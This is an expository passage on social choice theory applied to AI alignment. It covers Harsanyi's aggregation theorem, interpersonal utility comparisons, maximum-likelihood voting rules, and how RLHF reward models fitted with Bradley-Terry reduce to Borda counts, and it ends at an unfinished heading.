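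Sen proved in 1970 that cardinal utilities alone do not avoid Arrow's impossibility if each person's zero and unit can change independently. IIA here allows only people's utilities for a and b to affect how society ranks a and b. Ann's utilities for a and b are 1 and 0.05, but changing her zero and unit can turn them into 1 and 0.99, or 1,000 and 0. These changes preserve only the fact that her utility for a is higher, which her ranking already showed.

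New rules become available once some comparison between people is meaningful. In the table, uᵢ is person i's utility.

| What we can compare between people | Changes that make no difference | A rule this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | uᵢ → aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, with aᵢ > 0 | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Who is better off | uᵢ → f(uᵢ), with the same increasing f for everyone | Maximin: prefer the option whose worst-off person is better off |
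| Sizes of gains and losses | uᵢ → auᵢ + bᵢ, with the same a > 0 for everyone | Utilitarianism: prefer the option with the larger sum |
| Who is above or below zero | uᵢ → fᵢ(uᵢ), with each fᵢ increasing and fᵢ(0) = 0 | Head count: prefer the option that leaves fewer people below zero, with a fixed person's preference breaking ties |

Even complete comparability leaves a choice between rules. Suppose one option gives Ann 10 and Ben 1, and another gives Ann 4 and Ben 2, all on a common scale. The sum favours the first option, by 11 to 6, and maximin favours the second. Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved in 1978 that when both levels and gains are comparable, a short list of conditions leaves only two kinds of rule. These are rules that are utilitarian apart from how they treat ties, and leximin, which looks at the worst-off person first and uses the next worst-off to break ties. The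 conditions include Arrow's, equal treatment of persons, and a requirement that the person who will be best off anyway does not always get their way. Choosing between the two kinds of rule requires a judgment about how much priority to give the worst-off, which facts about how much Ann gains cannot settle.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The economist John Harsanyi arrived at a weighted sum without assuming any comparison between people. His theorem appeared in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its assumptions for a fixed population and a finite set of outcomes:

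- Each person's preferences between lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The collective ranking of lotteries obeys them too.
- If everyone finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q, then p ranks at least as high as q, and if someone also strictly prefers p, then p ranks strictly higher.

It follows that there are positive weights w₁, …, wₙ such that the collective utility of an outcome x is

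U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

give or take a constant that makes no difference to the ranking.

Ann and Ben's case shows why. Imagine two lotteries with 21 tickets each. In the first lottery, 20 tickets give b and one gives d. In the second, one ticket gives a and 20 give c. Ann's expected utility is 1/21 in both, and Ben's is 20/21 in both. Both people are indifferent between the lotteries, so the collective ranking must put them level, and since it also obeys expected utility theory,

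20U(b) + U(d) = U(a) + 20U(c).

If we set U(d) to 0, this gives U(b) = 0.05U(a) + U(c). Since only Ann gains from a and only Ben gains from c, we can call U(a) Ann's weight, w_Ann, and U(c) Ben's weight, w_Ben. Then U(b) = 0.05w_Ann + w_Ben, as the theorem requires.

The general proof uses the same idea. If each person's expected utility is the same under two lotteries, the lotteries must rank equally, so collective utility depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. If we mix two lotteries half and half, each person's expected utility is midway between its values under the original two, and so is the collective utility. The same holds for any other proportion. A function that respects mixtures in this way is a weighted sum plus a constant. The unanimity condition then lets us choose positive weights.

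Arrow's result doesn't apply here, because Harsanyi's theorem concerns a single profile. Harsanyi's assumptions can be disputed, though. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to applying expected utility theory to the collective ranking. With equal weights on the numbers above, a and c both score 1, so tossing a coin between them also scores 1. But the toss gives Ann and Ben each a fair chance, and someone who cares about fairness may prefer it to handing the decision to one of them.

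### Two steps short of utilitarianism

Harsanyi thought he had given an argument for utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being. Sen and the economist John Weymark replied that his result was only about von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which come from people's attitudes to lotteries. Suppose b gives Ann half as much well-being as a, measured from c, but she enjoys gambling and would trade b for a 6% chance of a. Her utility for b would still be 0.05, and the option with the most total utility might not have the most total well-being.

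Harsanyi could not see what other measure of well-being Sen had in mind. Sen answered that the numbers could reflect introspection about how well off people are. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that when Bentham and Mill wrote about happiness, they had probably not settled on a precise way to measure the gaps between one person's better and worse states. If so, using lotteries to fix the measure would make a vague idea precise rather than confuse two different quantities, and the dispute would be about what a word means.

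Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's assumptions has to accept a ranking given by a weighted sum, whatever they call the things being added. This dispute therefore matters less for finding a collective objective than the question of how to set the weights. Greaves accepts the objection that the theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, but sets it aside to concentrate on the meaning of well-being.

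Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Ann and Ben's collective ranking puts a first if Ann's weight is more than about 1.05 times Ben's, and b first if it is less. Both rankings satisfy all of Harsanyi's assumptions. Requiring equal weights is not enough to fix the ranking, because multiplying Ann's utilities by 10 and dividing her weight by 10 leaves the ranking the same. Equal weights mean something only after someone has chosen a common unit of utility. Economists have proved versions of the theorem that add an equal-treatment condition and arrive at an unweighted sum, but these versions assume that differences in utility are already comparable between people. With n people there are n − 1 ratios of weights to fix, which for humanity is about eight billion.

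Work on AI has the same gap. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites Harsanyi's theorem to justify considering only weighted sums. It then takes the weights as given and works out which AI model would maximise the total, with optional limits on how much harm any person or group may suffer. This is a sensible division of labour, but it leaves the disputed part, choosing the weights, to someone else.

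Their model also implicitly sets a unit of utility, because it assumes that the larger the gap in a person's utility between two options, the more reliably the person picks the better one. With a gap of 1, the person picks it 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88%. If Ann and Ben care equally but Ben answers more carelessly, the model will assign him smaller utilities, so he will have less influence when their utilities are weighted equally.

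### Choosing a scale for Ann and Ben

One natural way to set a common unit is to score each person's worst option as 0 and best option as 1. The numbers above are already scaled this way. Another way is to divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation, so that each person's utilities are spread equally widely around that person's average. Ann's standard deviation is about 0.43 and Ben's is 0.5.

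| Scale | Total for a | Total for b | Total for c | Total for d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 0, best 1 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Divided by standard deviation | 2.35 | 2.12 | 2.00 | 0 |

Option b wins on the first scale and option a on the second. Both scales use the same data about Ann and Ben, and each applies the same rule to both people. Dividing by the standard deviation helps Ann because most of her utilities are near zero and one stands out, while Ben's are split evenly between high and low. One could call this fair compensation for Ann or an unearned bonus.

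Both scales also depend on which options are on the list. If we remove d, which neither of them wants, the standard deviations change, and b wins on the second scale by 2.23 to 2.17. On the first scale, adding an option e that Ann rates at 0 and Ben at −1 widens the gap between Ben's best and worst options. His preference for b over a then shrinks by half, and a wins by 1.50 to 1.05. An AI ranking outcomes for all humanity would have to measure everyone against some list of possible outcomes, and somebody would have to decide how wonderful or terrible the outcomes on that list may be.

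Scales of this sort use only the individual's own preferences. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, call this approach structuralist and illustrate it with a simpler scale, in which an option's utility is its position in the person's ranking. Adding up those positions across people gives the Borda count, so the choice between voting rules in the previous section becomes a choice between scales here.

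The philosopher Daniel Hausman has objected to matching people's best and worst options, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If one person is fully satisfied by cheap food and another only by caviar, treating them as equally well off when each gets their favourite meal may be unfair to the person with modest tastes.

### Harsanyi's argument that everyone shares one ranking

Some comparisons between people seem too obvious to depend on a choice of scale. One of Greaves and Lederman's examples is that a donor who gives $5 for a mosquito net loses much less than a child in a malarial region can expect to gain from sleeping under it. If such comparisons are facts, an AI with a good enough world model might find them, and the weights in Harsanyi's theorem would no longer be arbitrary.

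Harsanyi offered an account of where comparisons between people could come from. People have preferences about their own circumstances, but they can also compare lives, including the character of the person living them. Someone might prefer being Ann in outcome a to being Ben in outcome b. Philosophers call these extended preferences. If everyone had the same extended preferences, they would be a natural basis for comparing people.

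Harsanyi argued that everyone has the same preferences between lives, once the lives are described fully enough. The philosopher John Broome reconstructs the reasoning in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* (1993). Everyone's preferences have causes, such as genes and upbringing, and anyone subject to exactly the same causes would have the same preferences. So a single psychological law determines each person's preferences from their causes. If two people seem to rank two lives differently, the difference must have a cause, and we can add that cause to the description of the lives. Once the descriptions include every cause, everyone ranks the lives the same way.

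This is the most promising argument that an AI could discover humanity's objective. The psychological law would be an ordinary scientific fact, which an AI could infer from behaviour as part of its world model, and it would apparently yield comparisons between people without anyone choosing a scale.

Broome's objection is that the argument confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about. He considers someone whose taste for comfort (c) over excitement (e) grows with age (t). The formula

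U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

represents the person's preferences at each age. With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, U rises from 3.85 at age 40 to 3.93 at age 60. It would be a mistake to conclude that the person likes getting older. Dividing the formula by t/100 gives

V = log c + (100/t − 1) log e,

which represents exactly the same preferences at every age and explains them by the same cause. But V falls from 9.63 to 6.55 over the same twenty years. Neither formula contains any information about whether the person prefers being 40 or 60, because age appears in both only as a cause.

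Harsanyi's universal law has the same limitation. It gives a separate ranking of lives for each set of causes and does not combine these rankings into one. A world model could represent the law perfectly and predict everyone's preferences from their upbringing, yet still provide no grounds for choosing between the comparisons that follow from different versions of the formula.

Broome also gives a case in which extended preferences clearly differ. He would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, because he values the chance of adding to knowledge. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. Greaves and Lederman develop a similar case from Broome's later work, in which Olga values intellectual achievement and Neil values high earnings. Adding the causes of a taste for banking to the description of a banker's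 life doesn't make that life attractive to Olga, because her own upbringing still shapes what she thinks of that life and those causes together.

### Trying to repair the argument

A defender of Harsanyi can say that people would agree if they were rational and well informed. Broome finds this implausible, because he sees no error in either his own values or the financial adviser's. Greaves and Lederman think extended preferences make sense, since people can imagine being somebody else and care about it, but they argue that every version of the defender's reply has a serious drawback.

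If rationality requires only that a person's preferences be consistent and well informed, Olga might rationally prefer that she lead an academic life even if she had Neil's tastes and would not want one. When Neil disagrees with preferences like this, the result can be a cycle. Suppose Olga and Neil each prefer situation X to situation Y for themselves, but everyone would rather be Olga in Y than Neil in X, and Neil in Y than Olga in X. If we respect both each person's wishes about their own life and unanimous preferences, then being Olga in X is better than being Olga in Y, which is better than being Neil in X, which is better than being Neil in Y, which is better than being Olga in X.

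One can block the cycle by requiring that rational people's preferences never contradict the facts about which life is better. But if rational people may still disagree about everything else, there will be very few such facts. A single rational person who regards education as a curse would prevent a life with more education from being better than an otherwise similar life with less. Requiring rational people to agree completely removes that problem but makes the definitions circular, because rational preferences are then the ones that match the facts about better lives, and those facts are whatever rational people prefer.

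The remaining option is to accept that extended preferences differ and to combine them. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, show that this leads back to Arrow's problem. If the rule for combining them satisfies IIA and some other conditions, mostly weaker than Arrow's, then across a wide range of lives every person can veto the claim that one life is better than another. They advise looking for a rule that breaks IIA. That may well be good advice, but it means choosing an aggregation rule to obtain the comparisons that were supposed to make such a choice unnecessary.

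### Comparisons from other sources

These objections don't show that comparisons between people are meaningless. Broome is sure that they are possible, so he concludes that they must rest on something other than preferences. In *Extended preferences* (1998), he takes the failure to derive them from preferences alone as a reason to reject the view that preferences are our only source of information about well-being.

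One candidate is happiness. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng defends comparisons between people using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice, an idea from the 19th-century economist Francis Edgeworth. If each such increase matters equally for everyone, an AI with a good model of human minds might be able to count them. But this measures how people feel, which may differ from what they want. It would also give more weight to people who notice finer differences, which they may not deserve. A second candidate, which Greaves and Lederman mention and regard as largely unexplored, is that desires simply have strengths that one can compare across people. For example, a parent might judge that one child wants the last scoop of ice cream more than the other does.

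Comparisons may also be factual but rough. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, models them as an incomplete ordering, in which some pairs of people's situations have a definite order and others do not. If we knew only that Ann's unit is worth between half and twice Ben's, we could not rank a and b, since the winner changes at a ratio of about 1.05. But if Ann stood to lose her life and Ben an ice cream, no reasonable ratio would favour Ben. A collective objective based on rough comparisons would have gaps where people's stakes are similar, but would still give clear answers where one side has much more at stake.

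### When people also disagree about the facts

So far, everyone has agreed on the probabilities, but the two men in the duel from the first section disagree about who is likely to win. Suppose each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, and each thinks he has a 0.9 chance of winning. Each expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 from the duel, so both agree to fight. If both believed the chances were even, each would expect −2 and both would refuse.

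Harsanyi's theorem does not hold under disagreements like this. With equal weights, the collective utility of the duel is 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins, so no probability could make it better than not fighting. Yet both men prefer to fight, so the unanimity condition requires the collective ranking to favor the duel. The conflict disappears only if one man's weight is more than five times the other's. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that, in general, a group cannot combine its members' beliefs separately from their values and respect every unanimous choice without some form of dictatorship. Philippe Mongin, in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation* (1995), found a closely related conflict in a broader setting.

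In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed weakening the unanimity condition so that unanimous preferences bind the group only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. They proved that the collective utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, and the collective probability a weighted average of individual probabilities. In the duel example, the first man thinks he will win with probability 0.9, and the second man thinks the first will win with probability 0.1. An equal average gives 0.5, and at that probability the group rejects the duel.

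A world model could estimate the odds from the men's eyesight and shooting records, which would be better than averaging their own estimates. At least one man must be mistaken, because their chances of winning cannot add up to more than 1. If the true odds are even, each man wants to avoid the duel at those odds, so the better estimate settles the matter without any comparison between the two men.

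If the first man really has a 0.9 chance of winning, the better probability instead reveals a conflict between the two men's interests. The first man still expects 0.4, but the second now expects −4.4, so a weighted sum favours the duel only if the first man's weight is more than 11 times the second's. Most people would reject such a weighting, but that is a judgment about how much each man's interests count, and the shooting records are not evidence for or against it.

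To correct people's beliefs, an AI also has to separate those beliefs from their values. A man who is willing to fight may be overconfident, or he may think the odds are even and value losing at only −0.2. In the second case he also expects 0.4, and learning the correct odds will not change his mind. An AI could tell the two cases apart if it could predict what he would choose in gambles with stated odds.

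Using the corrected beliefs would still have to be justified. Greaves mentions an argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people are sovereign over their tastes, but that their factual beliefs do not deserve the same deference. This is persuasive for the odds in a duel, where there is a clear standard of accuracy. It is less persuasive for a rare event such as a war between nuclear powers, where there is little data and an AI's estimate depends heavily on its priors. People who reject that estimate may simply have different priors, and overriding their beliefs would need a further reason.

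## Statistical inference of a shared objective from conflicting judgments

The two duellists disagreed about odds that had a true value, so at least one of them was mistaken. If all disagreement about what to do were of this kind, each vote would be a fallible reading of one correct answer. Combining votes would mean estimating that answer, much as a surveyor combines measurements that don't quite match, and nobody would have to weigh one person's wishes against another's. This argument, which goes back to Condorcet's work of 1785, is the best formal case that humanity has an objective an AI could infer.

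### Condorcet's model and Young's solution

In a simple model, one of two options is better, and each voter independently picks it with the same probability p, which is greater than one-half. If p is 0.6, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters and about 98% of the time with 101.

We can also reason backwards from the votes. If x people choose the first option and y people choose the second, then

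probability of these votes if the first is better / probability if the second is better = (p / (1 − p))ˣ⁻ʸ.

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true. The hypothesis with the highest likelihood, here the option with more votes, is the maximum-likelihood estimate. If both hypotheses were equally probable before the vote, the ratio of their likelihoods also gives the odds between them afterwards.

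With more than two options, each hypothesis is a complete ranking. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, lists Condorcet's assumptions for this case. All rankings are equally probable at first. Each voter compares every pair of options and gets each comparison right with probability p. A voter's judgment on one pair is independent of their judgments on other pairs and of everyone else's judgments. Condorcet solved the problem for up to three options, and in 1988 the economist Peyton Young solved it for any number of options.

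Five options make ten pairs. A ballot that agrees with the true ranking on k of the ten has probability pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ. Multiplying these probabilities over all the voters gives the ranking's likelihood, which depends only on the total number of pairwise agreements between the ballots and the ranking, and rises with that number. The maximum-likelihood ranking is therefore the one with the most agreements. Choosing this ranking is called the Kemeny rule, after the mathematician John Kemeny, who proposed it in 1959.

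(Independent judgments could leave a voter preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Young's solution allows such ballots. A common variant, the Mallows model, throws them out and draws again, which doesn't change the most likely ranking.)

The Kemeny rule gives a ranking even when majorities form a cycle. Of the hundred people in the first section, 65 prefer A to B, 75 prefer B to C, and 60 prefer C to A. The ranking A, B, C agrees with 180 of their 300 comparisons, and the runner-up, B, C, A, agrees with 170. If p is 0.6, the ballots are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as probable if the true ranking is A, B, C as if it is B, C, A. Under Condorcet's assumptions, the cycle comes from chance errors in people's judgments, and the true ranking can still be estimated.

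### Three readings of the 55 ballots

In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2012, first presented in 2005), Conitzer and Sandholm started with familiar voting rules and looked for noise models that would justify them. This reversed Condorcet's approach of starting with a noise model and deriving a voting rule.

"Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators" shows that every rule that awards points by position picks the option most likely to be best under some model of how voters err. Suppose w is the best option, and the probability of a ballot is proportional to 2ˢ, where s is the number of points the ballot gives w. If voters' ballots are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives a result proportional to 2 to the power of w's total score. The option with the highest score is therefore the most likely to be best.

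Under this noise model, with Borda points and five options, a voter puts the best option first with probability 16/31 and second with probability 8/31, with the probability halving at each place down to 1/31 for last. Under the noise model for plurality voting, which gives a single point for first place, a voter puts the best option first with probability 1/3 and in each other place with probability 1/6.

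The 55 ballots from the section on rankings, which elected five different winners under five methods, show how much depends on this assumption.

| Assumption about how voters err | Most likely truth | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A ballot's probability doubles with each Borda point it gives the best option | D is best | 4 to 1 over E |
| A ballot's probability doubles if it puts the best option first | A is best | 64 to 1 over B |
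| Voters rank each pair correctly with probability 0.6 | The ranking is E, D, C, B, A | 1.5 to 1 over D, E, C, B, A |

The ratios come from the counts. D has 136 Borda points and E has 134, a difference of 2, so the ratio is 2², or 4. A has 18 first places and B has 12, a difference of 6, so the ratio is 2⁶, or 64. The ranking E, D, C, B, A agrees with the voters on 356 of 550 comparisons. Swapping D and E loses one agreement, because 28 people prefer E and 27 prefer D. Each agreement contributes a factor of 0.6/0.4, so the ratio is 1.5.

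Each inference is valid given its noise model, but the noise model now determines how judgments are combined, as the voting rule did before. For example, assuming that the best option is half as likely to be ranked second as first, and half as likely to be ranked third as second, weights positions as the Borda count does. Choosing an aggregation rule is still necessary, but the choice is now between descriptions of human error, which sounds more like a question of fact.

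Under Condorcet's noise model, the option most likely to be best can change with how often voters err, even when the ballots stay the same. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (Procaccia, Reddi and Shah, 2012) describes and extends a finding of Young's. The Kemeny ranking is the most likely ranking at every noise level, but when voters do barely better than chance, the single option most likely to be best is the Borda winner. In the 55-ballot example, the option most likely to be best is D if p is 0.52 and E if p is 0.53. At 0.52, the most likely ranking still starts with E, but the 24 rankings that start with D are together slightly more probable than the 24 that start with E.

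### Rules with and without a noise model

Some common voting rules are not maximum-likelihood estimates for any noise model in which voters err independently and in the same way. Conitzer and Sandholm test for this by checking whether a rule can pick the same winner in two groups of ballots but a different winner when the groups are merged. A rule that does so fails, because the likelihood for the merged ballots is the product of the likelihoods for the two groups, so a hypothesis with the highest likelihood for each group must also have the highest likelihood for both together.

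Instant runoff voting fails in this way. In a group of 13 voters, suppose six rank the options b, a, c, four rank them a, b, c, and three rank them c, a, b. Option c has the fewest first places and is eliminated, its three votes go to a, and a beats b by seven to six. In a second group of 13, the roles of b and c are reversed, and a wins again. When the groups are merged, b and c have nine first places each and a has eight, so a is eliminated first.

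| Rule | Can estimate the best option | Can estimate the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda and other points rules | Yes | Yes |
| Instant runoff | No | Yes |
| Copeland (count the majority contests won and lost), maximin, ranked pairs, Bucklin | No | No |

This test excludes some voting rules, and Conitzer and Sandholm suggest that the rules that pass are more natural when the purpose of voting is to pool information. But rules that pass still give different results for the 55 ballots, as the three readings show.

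The test also relies on independent errors. Without that assumption, every rule is a maximum-likelihood estimate under some noise model. For any rule, we can suppose that the electorate as a whole only produces ballots from which the rule recovers the truth, whatever the truth is. The rule's answer is then the only hypothesis that could have produced the ballots. This noise model is implausible for most rules, but real voters' errors aren't independent either, because voters read the same newspapers and talk to each other. Some assumption has to replace independence, and the choice affects which rules have a statistical justification.

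### Whether votes can test a noise model

A noise model makes predictions, so ballots can count against it. The 55 ballots count against all three of the models above.

A is first on 18 ballots and last on all the other 37. If A were best and the plurality noise model were right, A should be first on about 18 ballots, which matches, but last on only about nine. If D were best and the Borda noise model were right, D should be first on about 28 ballots, but it is first on nine and second or third on 36. If the true ranking were E, D, C, B, A and p were 0.6 in the Mallows model, A should be first on about four ballots and second, third or fourth on about 30. Changing p doesn't fix this, because the model always makes A less likely to be first than to be in any one of those middle places.

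The ballots look more like the work of two camps, one that loves A and one that hates it. They were invented to make voting rules disagree, so the misfit isn't evidence about real electorates, but it shows that a statistician can sometimes detect that a population has no single centre. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (Liu and Moitra, 2021) mentions models for such cases, in which the votes come from a mixture of two or more groups, each scattered around its own ranking. A mixture would probably fit the 55 ballots much better, but it would produce two rankings, which someone would have to combine.

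Even if a noise model with a single centre fits some real ballots very well, separating the truth from the error requires information from outside the ballots. If 60% of people choose X over Y, perhaps X is better and people are right 60% of the time, or perhaps Y is better and people are right 40% of the time because they share a bias. Both hypotheses fit equally well however many people vote. Condorcet rules out the second by assuming that p, the probability that a voter is right, is greater than one-half. For questions with checkable answers, we can test that assumption by scoring the same voters on similar questions that have already been settled. We can't test it this way for what humanity wants, because we have no settled answers to score people against.

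A model can also fit the ballots well when there is no correct answer. People's heights vary in a regular way around an average, but the average is not a height that people are trying to reach. A central ranking that predicts ballots well is what the first section called a modelling convenience. Calling it humanity's objective would require a reason to think that people were trying to perceive it.

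Liu and Moitra point out that a single unusual ballot can badly distort a maximum-likelihood estimate, and they construct an estimator that stays close to the true ranking even if almost a tenth of the voters collude to manipulate the result. This protection is valuable when there is a true ranking to find. But a sincere minority with unusual wishes can submit exactly the same ballots as saboteurs, so the estimator would limit the minority's influence too, even if that minority were almost a tenth of humanity, or roughly 800 million people.

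### Reward models as Borda counts

In RLHF, most developers fit the reward model using a noise model by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that each answer y has a reward r(y), the same for everyone, and that a person prefers y to another answer z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Developers train the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The model of Wojtowicz and colleagues in the previous section uses the same formula.

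*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows precisely what happens in an idealised case where people don't share one reward. The case has one prompt and a pool of possible answers. There are unlimited comparisons between answers drawn at random from the pool, and the model can give each answer any reward. P(y, z) is the share of people who prefer y to z. The argument has three steps.

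1. Training minimises the average of −P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all pairs.

2. A small increase in r(y) changes this quantity in proportion to the average, over all z in the pool, of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z). At the minimum, that average must be zero for every y. Hence

 average over z of P(y, z) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

3. The left side is the share of comparisons that y wins, which is its Borda score on a scale from 0 to 1. The right side is an increasing function of r(y), and it is the same function for every answer. So one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

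Halpern and colleagues trace the identity in step 2 to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Zermelo and several later writers assumed that the noise model was correct, but the proof never uses that assumption. Training recovers a shared reward if one produced the choices, but if people want different things, it still returns a ranking, which is the Borda ranking. The developer could not tell from the ranking alone which of these had happened.

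The reward model, if fitted to the 55 ballots, would rank D above E and predict that most people prefer D to E, although 28 of the 55 prefer E. Halpern and colleagues note that many projects first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict, treating the minority as noise. Fitting the model to those verdicts amounts to using the Copeland rule, which instead puts E first because a majority prefers E to each of the other four.

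Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the Borda result for RLHF in a paper on hidden context. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's data, such as which of two groups a person belongs to. A reward model without data on the groups averages over them, and the theorem shows that this average takes the form of a Borda count. It favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. People who want an AI to find common ground may welcome this, but critics of the Borda count object that it rewards blandness.

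Later training can turn a narrow Borda lead among the voters into a strong preference in the AI. After training in the standard set-up, the AI's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. D's two-point lead over E gives it a reward about 0.03 higher. If β is 100, training multiplies D's probability relative to E's by about 20.

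### Near-duplicates and broken unanimity

A reward model that reproduces the Borda count is also sensitive to which options are listed. Suppose someone adds B2, a rewording of B, to the 55 ballots, and everyone ranks it next to B. D gains a point from each of the 29 people who prefer D to B, and E gains one from each of the 33 who prefer E to B. D led E by 136 to 134 but now trails by 167 to 165, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

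Halpern and colleagues think this problem arises especially naturally with language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer. How often an answer appears in the pool then partly reflects the tendencies of the model that wrote it. They describe a fix by Procaccia and others that gives an answer less weight the more similar answers there are. A theorem guarantees that adding a near-copy changes the rewards only slightly, provided that people's preferences vary smoothly between similar answers. But someone must specify how to measure similarity, and people could disagree about exactly that, for example about whether "probably not" is a rewording of "no".

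Another failure arises because real reward models compute rewards from features of the text. This lets them score answers nobody has compared, but it also means they can't give each answer an arbitrary reward. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern et al., 2024) proves that linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, can reverse a unanimous preference.

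Their construction uses six answers with two features each, and the table illustrates it with numbers chosen for convenience. A 60% majority values both features (weights 1 and 3), while a 40% minority dislikes the first and ignores the second (weights −1 and 0). The last column gives the rewards from a linear Bradley-Terry model fitted to everyone's comparisons, which has weights of about 0.22 and 0.09.

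| Answer | Features | Majority's score | Minority's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.53 |
| X′ | 1.9, 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| Y | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.31 |
| Y′ | 0.9, 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| Z | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z′ | −0.1, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

Everyone prefers Z′ to Z, but the fitted model gives Z the higher reward. The big differences between the X, Y and Z answers dominate the fit, so the model puts most of its weight on the first feature, and Z′ has slightly less of that feature than Z. The majority accepts this loss because Z′ gains on the second feature, while the minority prefers having less of the first. A single pair of weights cannot represent both reasons for preferring Z′.

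This failure could not happen if rewards were unrestricted, because the Borda count always respects unanimity. Ge and colleagues proved that it can occur with many training losses, not only the Bradley-Terry loss, and designed a different rule for linear models that avoids it. According to Halpern and colleagues, later work extended the result to richer kinds of reward model. These proofs show that bad cases exist, but they don't estimate how common such cases are in practice. Even the part of a collective ranking that everyone agrees on, which is the best candidate for a fact about what a group wants, can therefore be lost when a reward model is fitted to people's comparisons.

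### What the comparisons leave out

Comparisons of this kind do not reveal which answer would benefit people most in total, even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. Suppose that rewards measure benefit on a scale everyone shares, and consider two populations choosing between the same two answers.

| Population | Preference for the first answer | How often people choose it | Average benefit from choosing it |
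|---|---|---|---|
| United | Everyone prefers it by 0.405 | 60% | 0.405 |
| Divided | 70% prefer it by 1.79; 30% prefer the other answer by 10 | 60% | −1.75 |

In the united population, each person chooses the first answer with probability σ(0.405), or 0.6. In the divided one, the 70% choose it 86% of the time and the 30% almost never do, so the overall rate is also 0.6. The first answer has the higher total benefit in the united population, but the second does in the divided one. A developer who collects one comparison from each person will see the same data in both cases.

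The cause is the shape of σ, which flattens as preferences get stronger. Someone who prefers an answer by 5 chooses it 99.3% of the time, so someone who prefers it by 10 can choose it only slightly more often. Halpern and colleagues show that the problem arises for every noise model in which choice probabilities are not proportional to the strength of preference.

Theorists measure the possible loss by distortion. They assume that everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that a person chooses y over z with probability σ(η(r(y) − r(z))), so a larger η means more reliable choices. A method's distortion is the greatest average benefit any answer could give, divided by the average benefit of the answer the method picks, in the worst case that fits the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report results by Gölz and others for large η. Picking the Borda winner has a distortion of at least about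 η and at most a constant multiple of η². No method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. A maximal lottery, which picks answers at random with carefully chosen probabilities, achieves this bound. If η is 20, the best guarantee is roughly a tenth of the possible benefit.

Reliable choices make the inference harder, because people who always choose what they prefer produce the same data whether the preference is trivial or desperate. When people choose erratically, the frequency of their choices varies with how much they care, so a statistician can estimate the strength of their preferences.

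Distortion measures the worst case, so typical losses may be far smaller. It also depends on fixing everyone's rewards between 0 and 1, one of the contestable scales from the previous section. Still, the bounds show that an AI can't reliably infer a collective objective from ordinary comparison data if that objective is defined as the greatest total benefit.

Getting slightly more information from each person helps a great deal. If we could ask each person the same question twice, with independent errors, the two answers would match 52% of the time in the united population and 83% of the time in the divided one. In practice people would remember their first answer, so researchers ask about different pairs. Halpern and colleagues review work by Chidambaram and others showing that, under mild conditions on how preferences depend on features, two comparisons per person are enough to recover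 what types of people there are and how common each type is. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can do something similar, and how long a person takes to choose may indicate how strongly they feel.

Such data would let an AI distinguish error from disagreement, at least partly. A person whose answers waver may be uncertain or indifferent, but when two people each answer consistently and differently, the difference between them is not random error around a shared judgment. Once the AI has identified the types of people, it still needs a rule for combining their judgments. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one answer worth 2 to everybody and another worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but multiplying people's benefits instead of adding them favours the first answer. Asking more questions about how much each person benefits would not show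 whether to multiply or add.

### When disagreement is error

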